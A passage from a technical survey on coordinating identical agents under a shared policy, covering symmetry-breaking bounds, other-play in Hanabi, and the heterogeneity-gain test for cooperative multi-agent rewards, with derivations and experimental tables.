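If messages are reliable and carry no penalty, a team can pool everything its members know, but two robots with identical histories have the same information to report. If both radio "I'll take A" at the same moment, the messages don't help them split up.

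The result depends on the symmetry of the network. In a star, the processor at the centre has more neighbours than the others, so it can become the leader. If the processors have distinct numbers, they can share them and choose the processor with the highest. Random draws also work when the agents can compare them. For example, two robots with radios can each toss a coin, report the outcome, and repeat until the outcomes differ.

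### Bounds for any number of agents and targets

The limit of one half is a special case of a bound for any number of agents. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of copies of one language model. It considers a single step in which $N$ agents each choose one of $K$ targets, with $K\ge N$. Each agent draws its target independently from the same distribution, which gives target $k$ probability $p_k$.

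The probability that they all choose the same target is $\sum_k p_k^N$. This equals 1 when the distribution puts all its weight on one target, so sharing a distribution does not limit how often they can agree.

The probability that they all choose different targets is

$$P_{\text{differ}} = N!\,F, \qquad F=\sum_{|S|=N}\ \prod_{k\in S} p_k.$$

The sum $F$ runs over all sets $S$ of $N$ different targets, and the factor $N!$ counts the ways to hand out one set among the agents. To find the largest value, pick any two targets $i$ and $j$, hold $p_i+p_j=s$ fixed, and leave the other probabilities alone. Then

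$$F = p_i\,p_j\,E_{N-2} + s\,E_{N-1} + E_N,$$

where $E_m$ is the same kind of sum over sets of $m$ of the remaining targets. Only the product $p_ip_j$ depends on how $s$ divides between the two targets, and it is largest when they get equal shares. Evening out any unequal pair therefore never lowers the probability, and the uniform distribution is best. (Yuan and colleagues get the same step from Maclaurin's inequality.) Under the uniform distribution the first agent can choose anything, the next avoids its target with probability $1-1/K$, the one after that avoids both with probability $1-2/K$, and so on:

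$$\max_p P_{\text{differ}} = \prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{n}{K}\right) < 1.$$

This is the birthday problem, the chance that $N$ people all have different birthdays, with targets in place of days. The bound depends only on $N$ and $K$, so a larger network or a better prompt cannot raise the chance of success above it. For two robots and two sites, the bound is one half. With eight targets, it is 0.66 for three agents and 0.21 for five. Ten agents need about 70 targets to have an even chance of avoiding every collision.

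For two agents and eight targets, the bound is $1-\tfrac18=\tfrac78$ in one step. Yuan and colleagues also compound it over the four steps that two agents need to take all eight targets. With eight, six, four and two targets left, the product is

$$\tfrac78\cdot\tfrac56\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{105}{384}\approx0.27.$$

The arithmetic is right, but the bound holds only if both agents draw from the same distribution at every step, and after one successful step they no longer have to. Each agent remembers which target it took and can see which other target is gone. A shared policy could have the agent whose target came earlier in the list take the first remaining target at every later step, while the other agent takes the second. Only the first draw is then random, so the team finishes in four steps with probability 7/8.

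Agents with steps to spare can also draw again after a collision. Yuan and colleagues allow ten steps, so agents with this policy would fail only if their first seven draws all collided, which happens about once in two million attempts. The language models they tested did far worse when nothing distinguished them, so they failed to find such a policy even though one exists.

### Agents that draw from different distributions

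Once their histories differ, agents can draw from different distributions even under one policy. Yuan and colleagues measure the difference between agents $i$ and $j$ by the *total variation distance*,

$$\delta_{ij}=1-\sum_k \min\!\left(p^{(i)}_k,p^{(j)}_k\right),$$

where $p^{(i)}$ is agent $i$'s distribution. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no target in common.

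Two agents choose the same target with probability $\sum_k p^{(i)}_k p^{(j)}_k$. A product of two probabilities is never larger than the smaller of them, so this is at most $1-\delta_{ij}$. A whole team agrees only if every pair does, so the most distant pair sets the limit:

$$P_{\text{agree}}\le 1-\delta_{\max}.$$

For the chance that all agents differ, one needs a lower limit on collisions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

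$$\sum_k p^{(i)}_k p^{(j)}_k \;\ge\; \frac1K\Big(\sum_k\sqrt{p^{(i)}_k p^{(j)}_k}\Big)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\delta_{ij})^2}{K},$$

and here the closest pair sets the limit:

$$P_{\text{differ}}\le 1-\frac{(1-\delta_{\min})^2}{K}.$$

With two robots and two sites, the first bound is exact, because robots whose distributions are at distance $\delta$ can meet with probability $1-\delta$. The second is exact only at $\delta=0$ and $\delta=1$. The highest probability of splitting is $(1+\delta^2)/2$, which the robots reach when one goes to A with probability $(1+\delta)/2$ and the other with probability $(1-\delta)/2$. At $\delta=\tfrac12$ that is 5/8, while the general bound allows 7/8.

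Under the two bounds, the robots need a distance of 1 to be sure of splitting and a distance of 0 to be sure of meeting, so no fixed distance suits a team that faces both tasks. Making two copies permanently different therefore lets them split reliably but prevents them from meeting reliably. Extra randomness has the same drawback, because when two robots draw from one distribution, any increase in their chance of splitting lowers their chance of meeting by the same amount.

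The team needs a distance that changes with the task. A shared policy can provide this if the robots' observations contain a stable difference, such as a number painted on each robot, which the policy uses when they must split and ignores when they must meet. Adding the number cannot lower the best return of a shared policy, because all the robots can follow the same rule of ignoring it.

### How far a shared policy can fall below the optimum

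Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the loss grows exponentially with the size of the team. An even number $n$ of agents each choose 0 or 1, once. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Separate policies earn 1. If a shared policy chooses 0 with probability $\theta$, each of the two winning outcomes has probability $\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}$. This is largest at $\theta=\tfrac12$, so the best return is

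$$2\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^{n/2}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{n/2}=\frac{2}{2^n}.$$

With two agents this is the split task and its score of one half. With ten agents the best return is already about 0.002.

The result is correct, but the game's reward is unusually strict. It fixes in advance which agents belong together, and only two of the $2^n$ joint actions earn anything. Suppose instead that any even division earned 1, as when ten robots must split equally between two sites and it doesn't matter which robot goes where. Agents that each flipped a fair coin would then succeed with probability $\binom{n}{n/2}/2^n$, which falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. If the reward fell in proportion to the imbalance, from 1 for an even division to 0 when all the agents chose the same action, their expected return would be $1-\binom{n}{n/2}/2^n$, which rises as the team grows.

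| Agents | Only the two fixed divisions pay | Any even division pays | Reward falls with imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.246 | 0.754 |
| 100 | about $10^{-30}$ | 0.080 | 0.920 |

How much reward agents lose by sharing a policy therefore depends heavily on how exact the division has to be. Kuba and colleagues use their example to argue for training a separate policy for each agent, but the agents in that example also observe nothing that would tell them apart. If each agent could observe its own number, a shared policy could assign one action to the first half and the other action to the second half, and earn a reward of 1.

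### When the best shared policy is stable

After training a shared policy, a designer might try to improve it further by letting the copies change separately. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, work out when this can help. Their main example has two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The taxis earn 2 if they serve both groups and 1 if they make the same trip, which is the split task with 1 added to every outcome. Under the best shared policy, each taxi chooses its trip by tossing its own fair coin, and the expected payoff is 1.5.

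They prove that any shared policy that no small change to the shared policy can improve is a *Nash equilibrium*: no single agent can raise the team's return by changing its own policy, however large the change. To see why, suppose that one agent could gain $g>0$ by switching to some action $a$ while the others carried on as before. Let all $N$ agents switch to $a$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Exactly one agent switches with probability close to $N\varepsilon$, and two or more switch with a probability of order $\varepsilon^2$. The return changes by

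$$N\varepsilon g + O(\varepsilon^2),$$

which is positive for small enough $\varepsilon$. A small change to the shared policy would then have improved it, which contradicts the assumption.

Retraining one copy while the others stay fixed therefore cannot raise the return, and at least two copies have to change. In the split task, robot 1 can switch from coin-tossing to always going to A without changing the return. Robot 2 can then raise the return by always going to B. The proof assumes that an agent can move a little probability onto any single action. Emmons and colleagues note that some policies cannot do this, such as one that draws a steering angle from a bell curve.

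Changing several agents' policies at once, however, can raise the return. If robot 1 leans slightly towards A, with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, and robot 2 leans equally towards B, the split return rises from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12+2\varepsilon^2$. Coin-tossing is the best shared policy, but any small shift by the two robots in opposite directions improves on it. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that, except in games with certain ties between payoffs, a locally best shared policy is still locally best when the agents may use different policies if and only if it is deterministic.

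A stable shared policy can still earn less than the agents could with different policies. In another of their examples, ten robots each choose a, b or c. They earn 1 if all choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and 0 otherwise. A shared policy that aimed for the larger reward would have each robot choose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, and it would succeed only about 39% of the time, so "everyone chooses a" is the best shared policy. It is also stable because no small change by any group of robots improves it, so gradual training would leave the team there even if each robot had its own network.

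Emmons and colleagues measured how often the best shared policy is unstable by generating 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions, then searching each game 20 times for its best shared policy. When the payoffs were random, the best policy they found was randomised, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the size of the game. When the highest payoffs always went to outcomes in which everyone chose the same action, the best policy they found was never unstable. These were one-shot games with generated payoffs, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often the best shared policy is unstable in real tasks, but they suggest that the instability is not limited to the split task.

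### When the agents do not share names

In the meet task, "always go to A" earns 1 only if both robots mean the same place by A. Suppose instead that each robot numbers the sites independently, with its site 1 equally likely to be either place. "Go to site 1" sends the robots to the same place half the time and to different places the other half. Blind robots then score 1/2 in both tasks, whatever they do. The score of a deterministic shared policy therefore rises from 0 to 1/2 in the split task and falls from 1 to 1/2 in the meet task.

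*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies a related problem, in which separate designers train agents that must work together without having practised together. The designers can agree on a training method but not on names for the states, actions and observations. In the paper's lever game, two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. If every lever gives a reward of 1, players without common names can only guess, and get 0.1 on average. If one lever gives 0.9 and the other nine give 1, both players should pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can identify without names. Guessing among the other nine would get them about 0.11 on average.

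An agent trained by ordinary *self-play*, with copies of itself or with fixed partners, never finds this answer. It settles on one of the levers with a reward of 1 and gets the full reward in training. An agent from another training run has probably settled on a different lever, so the two get no reward together.

*Other-play* changes what the training maximises. Hu, Lerer and colleagues define a symmetry $\phi$ as a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the transitions, rewards and observation probabilities unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Self-play maximises $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$, the expected return of the two players' policies. Other-play maximises

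$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\, J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after a random relabelling. "Pull lever 3" scores 1/9 by this measure, because the relabelling usually moves the partner to another lever, while "pull the 0.9 lever" still scores 0.9. In practice, each agent trains on its own randomly relabelled version of the task, with a new relabelling in every episode.

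They tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other hints. Swapping the colours of the cards leaves the game unchanged, so other-play shuffled the colours. They trained 12 agents with each training method, using different random seeds and networks. They then compared each agent's score with its usual partner to its score with partners from other runs, a pairing they call *cross-play*. The maximum score is 25.

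| Training method | With its training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play, with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task (predicting which cards are playable) | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| The same, with other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost the same in all four rows, so they don't predict how well an agent will play with a stranger. Twenty people from a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a leading self-play agent, averaging 9.15. The sample is small. Other-play also requires the designer to supply the game's symmetries, which are easy to see in Hanabi.

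Hu, Lerer and colleagues argued that other-play is the best method that designers with no shared labels could agree on. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that this holds only if the other-play objective has a single best policy. Their counterexample resembles a two-round meeting task. Two players each choose one of two levers in each round, earning 1 when they match and −1 when they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other chose. At first they can only choose at random. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or by both switching. If they don't, they choose at random again.

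Both conventions earn 0.5 on average, the most that other-play can achieve here, so separate training runs can end with either one. If one player repeats and the other switches, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the average falls to −0.5. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties of this kind, rather than poor optimisation, may explain the gap of about eight points between other-play's own-partner and cross-play scores in Hanabi, in the version without the extra task.

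They repair other-play by adding a tie-breaking rule that ranks the best policies. In their experiments, the rule is a neural network with fixed random weights that assigns a number to each possible course of play. Each designer trains up to 32 policies and keeps the one with the highest average number. They prove that other-play with such a rule is optimal for the problem as they formalise it, and in their two test games it came close to the best possible score.

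Treutlein and colleagues are dissatisfied with this solution because the random network is itself an arbitrary convention, which the original problem was meant to exclude. Designers who can agree on its weights could presumably also agree on names for the levers. Treutlein and colleagues prefer rules with a reason behind them, such as repeating a choice that has already worked. They therefore propose a stricter problem, in which designers may share general ideas about training but no random seeds, parameters or code. They concede that the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is vague, and leave a formal definition to later work.

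## Testing whether the task rewards agents for behaving differently

The split and meet tasks have the same robots, sites and moves, and differ only in their rewards. Robots that always act alike earn nothing in the split task and the full reward in the meet task. In most tasks it is harder to tell whether agents can earn more by behaving differently, and a designer would like to know this before training. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) offers a test for tasks in which agents divide their effort among several jobs, and it needs only the formula for the reward.

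### Efforts, scores and the team reward

There are $N$ agents and $M$ tasks. Agent $i$ puts effort $r_{ij}\ge 0$ into task $j$, and its efforts add up to at most 1. "Effort" here is any number that measures an agent's contribution, such as the share of its troops that a commander sends to a battlefield, or how close a robot is to a goal. An *inner function* $T$ turns all the agents' efforts on one task into a score, and an *outer function* $U$ combines the scores into the team reward:

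$$R(A)=U\big(T(a_1),\dots,T(a_M)\big).$$

$A$ is the table of efforts, with a row for each agent and a column for each task, and $a_j$ is column $j$. Both functions must be symmetric, so it doesn't matter which agent supplies an effort or which task earns a score. Neither function may decrease when one of its inputs increases, so holding back effort never helps, and one can assume that each agent's efforts add up to exactly 1.

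The two functions represent the job's requirements. If $T$ is the maximum, one fully committed agent is enough to complete a task, such as plugging a leak. If $T$ is the minimum, the least committed agent determines the task's score, as when all the agents have to lift a heavy beam together. If the outer function is the minimum, the reward depends on the worst-served task, so the team can't neglect any task. If it is the maximum, only the best-served task counts.

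Agents behave identically when all the rows of $A$ are the same. The *heterogeneity gain* is the best reward over all allocations, minus the best reward over allocations with identical rows:

$$\Delta R=\max_{A}R(A)-\max_{A\text{ with identical rows}}R(A).$$

It is never negative, because agents that are free to differ can also choose to act alike.

### Measuring how unevenly agents share a task

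Whether the gain is positive depends mainly on how the inner function responds when the same total effort comes from fewer agents. To make "fewer agents" precise, Amir and colleagues use a standard ordering called *majorisation*. Write $x_{(1)}\ge x_{(2)}\ge\dots$ for the entries of a vector $x$ in descending order. Then $x$ majorises $y$, written $x\succ y$, if the two have the same total and

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}x_{(i)}\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}y_{(i)}\qquad\text{for every }k.$$

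For two agents, $(1,0)\succ(0.7,0.3)\succ(0.5,0.5)$. Moving effort from agents with more to agents with less can always turn the more uneven vector into the more even one.

A symmetric function $f$ is *Schur-convex* if $x\succ y$ implies $f(x)\ge f(y)$, so concentrating effort never lowers $f$. It is *Schur-concave* if $x\succ y$ implies $f(x)\le f(y)$. Either property is strict if the inequality is strict whenever $x$ and $y$ are not reorderings of each other.

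| Inner function | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 1 | 0.58 | 0.5 | Schur-convex |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Schur-convex |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Schur-concave |
| Sum of square roots | 1 | 1.38 | 1.41 | Schur-concave |

Many rewards use an inner function of the form $\sum_i g(r_{ij})$, which is Schur-convex if $g$ is convex and Schur-concave if $g$ is concave, so ordinary calculus is enough to check which case applies.

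### What the curvature settles

If the inner function is Schur-concave, the gain is zero. Replacing every agent's row in an allocation with the average of all the rows keeps the total effort on each task the same but spreads it evenly. No task's score falls, so the outer function can't fall either. Therefore, for any allocation, there is one at least as good in which all agents have the same row.

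If the inner function is strictly Schur-convex and the outer function rises strictly with every score, the gain is positive unless every best identical allocation puts all agents' effort into a single task. For example, if two agents each put 0.7 of their effort into task A and 0.3 into task B, the totals are 1.4 and 0.6. The totals stay the same if agent 1 instead puts all its effort into A while agent 2 puts 0.4 into A and 0.6 into B, but the efforts on A change from $(0.7,0.7)$ to $(1,0.4)$ and those on B from $(0.3,0.3)$ to $(0,0.6)$. Both are now more uneven, so both scores rise, and so does the reward. The same rearrangement works for any number of agents and tasks, unless all agents already put all their effort into one task.

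In the exceptional case the gain can be zero or positive. Suppose two agents face two tasks. If the inner function is the sum of squares and the outer function is the plain sum, putting both agents on one task earns 2 and no other allocation earns more, so the gain is zero. If the inner function is the maximum and the outer function is the sum of squares, the best identical allocation puts both agents on one task and earns 1, but one agent on each task earns $1^2+1^2=2$, so the gain is 1. Amir and colleagues show that the exception disappears when the inner function is a sum of strictly convex terms and the outer function is a sum of strictly concave ones, all of them zero at zero. Splitting up then earns more than crowding onto one task, so the gain is always positive.

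The result for the outer function has stricter conditions. Task scores must never be negative, a task without effort must score zero, and the scores must add up to the same total $C$ however the agents divide their effort. If the outer function is then strictly Schur-convex, the gain is zero, because agents can all choose the same task while acting alike, and the resulting scores $(C,0,\dots,0)$ majorise any others with that total. The result can fail if the total varies. In the example with the inner maximum, the outer function is strictly Schur-convex, yet the gain is 1 because splitting up raises the total score from 1 to 2.

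### The nine simplest rewards

Amir and colleagues work out the gain for every combination of minimum, mean and maximum, both when agents can divide their effort and when each must pick one task.

| Outer function | Effort | Inner min | Inner mean | Inner max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min | Divisible | 0 | 0 | $(M-1)/M$ |
| Min | One task each | 0 | $\lfloor N/M\rfloor/N$ | 1 if $N\ge M$, else 0 |
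| Mean | Divisible | 0 | 0 | $(M-1)/M$ |
| Mean | One task each | 0 | 0 | $(\min\{M,N\}-1)/M$ |
| Max | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entries $(M-1)/M$ hold only if there are at least as many agents as tasks. With two agents, three tasks and an outer minimum over an inner maximum, the best reward is $1/2$, which requires one agent to split its effort equally between two tasks. Identical agents get at most $1/3$, so the gain is $1/6$ rather than $2/3$. The theorem about strictly Schur-convex inner functions also doesn't cover the outer minimum, because raising the better of two scores doesn't change the minimum, so the gain is calculated directly.

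Suppose two agents put fractions $x$ and $y$ of their effort into task A and the rest into task B. If $x=y$, the tasks score $x$ and $1-x$ under all three inner functions, so the best reward for identical agents is $1/2$ with an outer minimum or mean and 1 with an outer maximum. If the agents differ, the two scores add up to $1-|x-y|$ with an inner minimum, 1 with an inner mean and $1+|x-y|$ with an inner maximum, so differing raises the total only with an inner maximum. In that case, $x=1$ and $y=0$ give both tasks a score of 1, and the team earns 1 under any outer function. The gain over identical agents is therefore $1/2$ with an outer minimum or mean and 0 with an outer maximum.

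If each agent must pick one task, their only choice is to pick the same task or different ones. The table lists the reward for the same task first, then the reward for different tasks.

| Outer function | Inner min | Inner mean | Inner max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min | 0, 0 | 0, ½ | 0, 1 |
| Mean | ½, 0 | ½, ½ | ½, 1 |
| Max | 1, 0 | 1, ½ | 1, 1 |

The gain is how much more reward the agents get by splitting up, or zero if they get no more. The top right cell is the split task, and the bottom left is the meet task. The game with two taxis and two groups of passengers corresponds to the mean-over-maximum case, with all rewards doubled.

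With an outer minimum and an inner mean, the gain is $1/2$ for agents that must each pick one task and zero for agents that can divide their effort. The mean is Schur-concave, but the averaging argument works only if an agent can do half of each job. Two well-known games show the same contrast. In the team version of Colonel Blotto, several commanders divide equal armies among battlefields against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Each battlefield's score depends only on the total number of troops there, so commanders who all divide their armies the same way can do as well as commanders who divide them differently. In level-based foraging, agents on a grid collect food items, each of which needs a certain number of agents. The score again depends only on the total at each item, but an agent can't be in two places at once. If six agents face three items that need two agents each, agents that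 all go to the same place collect one item, while three pairs collect all three.

### The comparison with identical behaviour

The gain measures the advantage over agents that all make the same allocation, and a shared policy can do better than that by randomising. In the split task the gain is 1, but two robots that toss fair coins earn half of that on average. In a second example, four agents each pick one of four tasks, and the reward is an outer mean over tasks of an inner maximum over agents. Identical agents cover one task and earn 0.25, so the gain is 0.75. If each agent picks its task at random, the team covers $1-(3/4)^4\approx 68\%$ of the tasks on average, so separate policies add only about 0.32. A positive gain is a reason to want agents that behave differently, but it doesn't show that they need different networks.

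### Training teams on the same rewards

The theorems describe the best possible allocations, which a trained team may not find. Amir and colleagues therefore trained teams in which every agent had its own network and teams that shared one, and measured the gain as the difference between their returns. They began with one-step games without observations, which match the theory exactly. The table shows the measured gains for the three rewards that have a positive entry above, with the predicted gains in brackets.

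| Agents, tasks | Effort | Seeds | Min over mean | Min over max | Mean over max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | Divisible | 9 | 0.000 (0) | 0.504 (0.5) | 0.496 (0.5) |
| 4, 4 | Divisible | 9 | 0.000 (0) | 0.690 (0.75) | 0.722 (0.75) |
| 2, 2 | One task each | 9 | 0.5 (0.5) | 1 (1) | 0.5 (0.5) |
| 4, 4 | One task each | 9 | 0.25 (0.25) | 1 (1) | 0.75 (0.75) |
| 8, 8 | One task each | 8 | 0.125 (0.125) | 1 (1) | 0.875 (0.875) |
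| 11, 2 | One task each | 8 | 0.455 (5/11) | 1 (1) | 0.5 (0.5) |

When agents picked one task each, these gains matched the prediction in every run. When agents could divide their effort, the gains came close to the prediction, though four agents fell about 0.06 short with the outer minimum. Four agents gained 0.75 under the mean over the maximum, which shows that the agents with a shared network always chose the same task when tested, since random choices would have earned them far more than 0.25. The experiments therefore use the same strict baseline as the theory.

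Some measured gains were negative, although the gain as defined cannot be. With eight agents and eight tasks, the gain was $-0.75\pm0.5$ for the maximum over the minimum, a reward that pays 1 if all eight agents pick the same task and nothing otherwise. Agents picking at random all agree about once in two million attempts. In a shared network, any bias towards one task affects all eight agents at once. Separate networks have to develop the same bias independently, and they learned it more slowly. The mean over the minimum gave $-0.094\pm0.068$, which is the same shortfall on a reward one eighth as large. According to Amir and colleagues, longer training brings these negative gains to zero.

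### Goals, tag and football

The other experiments use simulated agents that move over many steps. In Multi-goal-capture, two agents steer towards two goals. Each observes where the goals are relative to itself but can't see its partner. Agent $i$'s effort on goal 1 is $d_{i2}/(d_{i1}+d_{i2})$, where $d_{i1}$ and $d_{i2}$ are its distances to the two goals. The effort is 1 at goal 1, 0 at goal 2 and $1/2$ midway between them. In tag, two chasers pursue two escapers, and the team earns a reward only for captures, so an agent can't half-complete a task. The table gives means and standard deviations over nine seeds, with 30 million frames of training.

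| Reward (outer over inner) | Multi-goal-capture | Two-on-two tag |
|---|---|---|
| Min over min | 0.00 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Min over mean | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 1.68 ± 0.24 |
| Min over max | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 3.47 ± 0.23 |
| Mean over min | −0.03 ± 0.01 | −0.03 ± 0.04 |
| Mean over mean | 0.00 ± 0.00 | −0.02 ± 0.06 |
| Mean over max | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.36 ± 1.44 |
| Max over min | −0.08 ± 0.06 | −0.02 ± 0.09 |
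| Max over mean | −0.07 ± 0.08 | −0.11 ± 0.18 |
| Max over max | 0.00 ± 0.00 | −0.30 ± 0.15 |

The positive gains occur where the theory predicts them. The minimum over the mean gives a clear gain in tag and none in Multi-goal-capture, as expected if captures are all-or-nothing and closeness to a goal varies by degree. The weakest result is for the mean over the maximum in tag, where the average gain is positive but the standard deviation is four times as large, so nine seeds are too few to distinguish it from zero.

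In Multi-goal-capture with the minimum over the maximum, agents with a shared network steered for the midpoint between the goals, which is the best that identical agents can do. Agents with separate networks went to different goals. They took wide, diverging paths instead of heading straight there, probably because moving away from the other goal also raises an agent's measured effort. The gain of 0.21 may come partly from shared networks falling short of their own optimum. In theory, the outer minimum and the outer mean give the same gain, but the measured gain is smaller for the mean. Amir and colleagues explain this by noting that many identical policies are equally good under the mean, while only the midpoint is best under the minimum and shared networks seldom find it. The gain also shrinks when the agents can sense each other.

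A repeat of the tag experiment used eight chasers and three escapers, with eight seeds. On the two rewards with a predicted gain, separate networks improved on a shared one by $1.24\pm0.62$ and $0.11\pm0.08$. On three control rewards with no predicted gain, the differences were $-0.20\pm0.05$, $-0.99\pm1.03$ and $-3.71\pm2.49$. The signs match the predictions, but in this larger team separate networks did much worse than a shared one on some of the controls. Giving every agent its own network as a precaution may therefore hurt training.

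The football task uses a reward that only partly fits the theory. Two learning agents start at midfield with the ball ahead of them, and a scripted defender chases it. The team earns a reward for moving the ball towards the goal and keeping the defender away from it. Amir and colleagues added a second component that treats "get to the ball" and "get to the defender" as two tasks. Over six seeds, the gain was $1.76\pm0.72$ for the minimum over the maximum and $1.18\pm0.11$ for the mean over the maximum. It was $0.01\pm0.07$ for the mean over the mean and $-0.08\pm0.73$ for the minimum over the minimum. These near-zero controls suggest that the gain came from the added component and not from football itself. This is only one scenario, and Amir and colleagues ask for further tests before anyone relies on the result for mixed rewards.

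### Searching for rewards that favour difference

For rewards too complicated to analyse, Amir and colleagues built an algorithm called Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS). It trains a team with separate networks and a team with a shared network in the same simulated environment, and measures the gain between them. It then calculates how small changes in the reward's parameters would affect the gain, adjusts them to raise it, and repeats. Adjusting them to lower the gain instead finds rewards for which a shared network is enough. They tested the algorithm on Multi-goal-capture, using inner and outer functions that are each Schur-convex when a parameter is positive and Schur-concave when it is negative. They deliberately started with $-5$ for the inner function and $+5$ for the outer one, the opposite of the signs predicted to give a high gain. After 100 million frames, the parameters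 had switched to the predicted signs, averaging about $+23$ and $-17$ over three seeds. The search added about a quarter to the training time. It needs a differentiable simulator, and Amir and colleagues have no proof that it always converges.

### Where the test does not reach

The theorems cover only the reward, but the transition function can also make it necessary for agents to behave differently. Suppose that each robot inside a room earns the team half a point, and that the door admits one robot at a time, so two robots that push at it together both stay outside. The reward is a sum, so the predicted gain from behaving differently is zero, yet robots that always move alike never get in. Amir and colleagues leave open the question of when transitions favour agents that behave differently.

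*Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (2025) uses features of the environment to predict whether agents will specialise. It adapts Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for the most that extra processors can speed up a program when part of the work can't run in parallel. The more of a task the agents can do in parallel, the better generalists, who each do every part, perform relative to specialists. In three experiments with the cooking game Overcooked, this measure predicted with high accuracy whether trained agents specialised. The kitchen layout could encourage or prevent specialised roles even when the training method did nothing to promote them. The model doesn't account for agents switching roles or for the extra effort of coordinating a larger team.

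The curvature test also applies only when the reward can be written in terms of the agents' efforts on separate tasks. Amir and colleagues mention several robots handling one object as a case that may not fit. Their symmetric functions assume that the agents are interchangeable, which a designer can check first with Wang and Lawry's exchange test.

The test also does not predict what a particular learning algorithm will find, as the negative gains show. A designer can instead adjust how differently the agents behave while they learn. *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for this called Adaptive Diversity Control. Extremum-seeking control varies a setting slightly and moves it in whichever direction improves the result. Such a method can respond to what the agents achieve, but the designer cannot use it to find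 out before training whether the task rewards different behaviour.

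## Letting identical agents sense one another

When a task rewards agents for behaving differently, identical agents with one shared policy need a way to end up in different roles. One way is to let them see each other. In the split task, blind robots with a shared policy succeed at most half the time, because neither can tell whether their coin tosses matched. Sighted robots observe "together" or "apart" after each step, so they can toss a fair coin to choose the next site while together and stay where they are once apart.

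Each toss separates the robots with probability one half. They are still together after $k$ steps with probability $2^{-k}$, so they have split up by step $k$ with probability

$$1-2^{-k}.$$

This is 0.5 after one step, 0.94 after four and 0.999 after ten.

No shared policy can do better. The robots have equal histories until they first act differently, so at each step until then they separate with probability at most one half, as blind robots do. The chance that they have not separated after $k$ steps is therefore at least $2^{-k}$.

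The rule works only if each robot can toss a coin and see the other. Without the coin, robots with equal histories keep taking the same actions, so they repeat the same mistake even though they can see each other. A robot that can't see the other doesn't know when to stop tossing.

| Best return in the split task with $H$ steps, shared policy | Deterministic | May randomise |
|---|---|---|
| Blind robots | 0 | 1/2 |
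| Sighted robots | 0 | $1-2^{-H}$ |

The robots also need to remember which site they last chose, or they can't stay there. Their coin tosses must be independent, because two copies of a program that start from the same random seed get the same sequence of tosses and never separate.

Broadcasting random bits can replace seeing the other robot. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) considers $n$ identical players who each draw $k$ random bits, broadcast them, and must then all choose different actions. At best, they succeed with the probability that all the bit strings differ, which for two players is again $1-2^{-k}$. Each step of tossing and looking is thus equivalent to one broadcast bit, though it uses a move instead of a message. For larger teams this is the birthday problem with $2^k$ strings in place of days, so ten robots with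 ten bits each succeed about 96% of the time.

The same observation also helps robots that want to meet. If they have no common names for the sites, robots that cannot sense each other meet only half the time, but those that can are able to choose sites at random until they meet and then stay there.

### Starting positions in place of a coin

The robots need a coin because they start at the same depot. Suppose instead that they start at different points on a line, with A at the left end and B at the right, and that each can see where the other is. A shared policy can then send the robot on the left to A and the robot on the right to B. This always works in one step, without randomness.

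The robots need to see each other here too. A starting position that the teammate can't observe is like a private coin flip made before the task began. If each robot goes to the nearer site and their starting points are independent, they split up half the time.

The same limit applies in Multi-goal-capture, the task in which two simulated agents steer towards two goals and a shared network took both to the midpoint. Take the reward that depends on the worse-served goal, where each goal's score is the larger of the two agents' efforts. Write the agents' efforts on goal 1 as $\tfrac12+u$ and $\tfrac12+v$. The reward is $\tfrac12+\min(|u|,|v|)$ if the agents are on opposite sides of the midpoint and $\tfrac12-\min(|u|,|v|)$ if they are on the same side. Suppose the agents can't sense or affect each other and start at independent points drawn from one distribution. Under a shared policy, $u$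 and $v$ are then independent draws from one distribution as well. Let $p_t$ be the probability that an agent's effort leans towards goal 1 by more than $t$, and $q_t$ the same for goal 2. The expected reward at any step is

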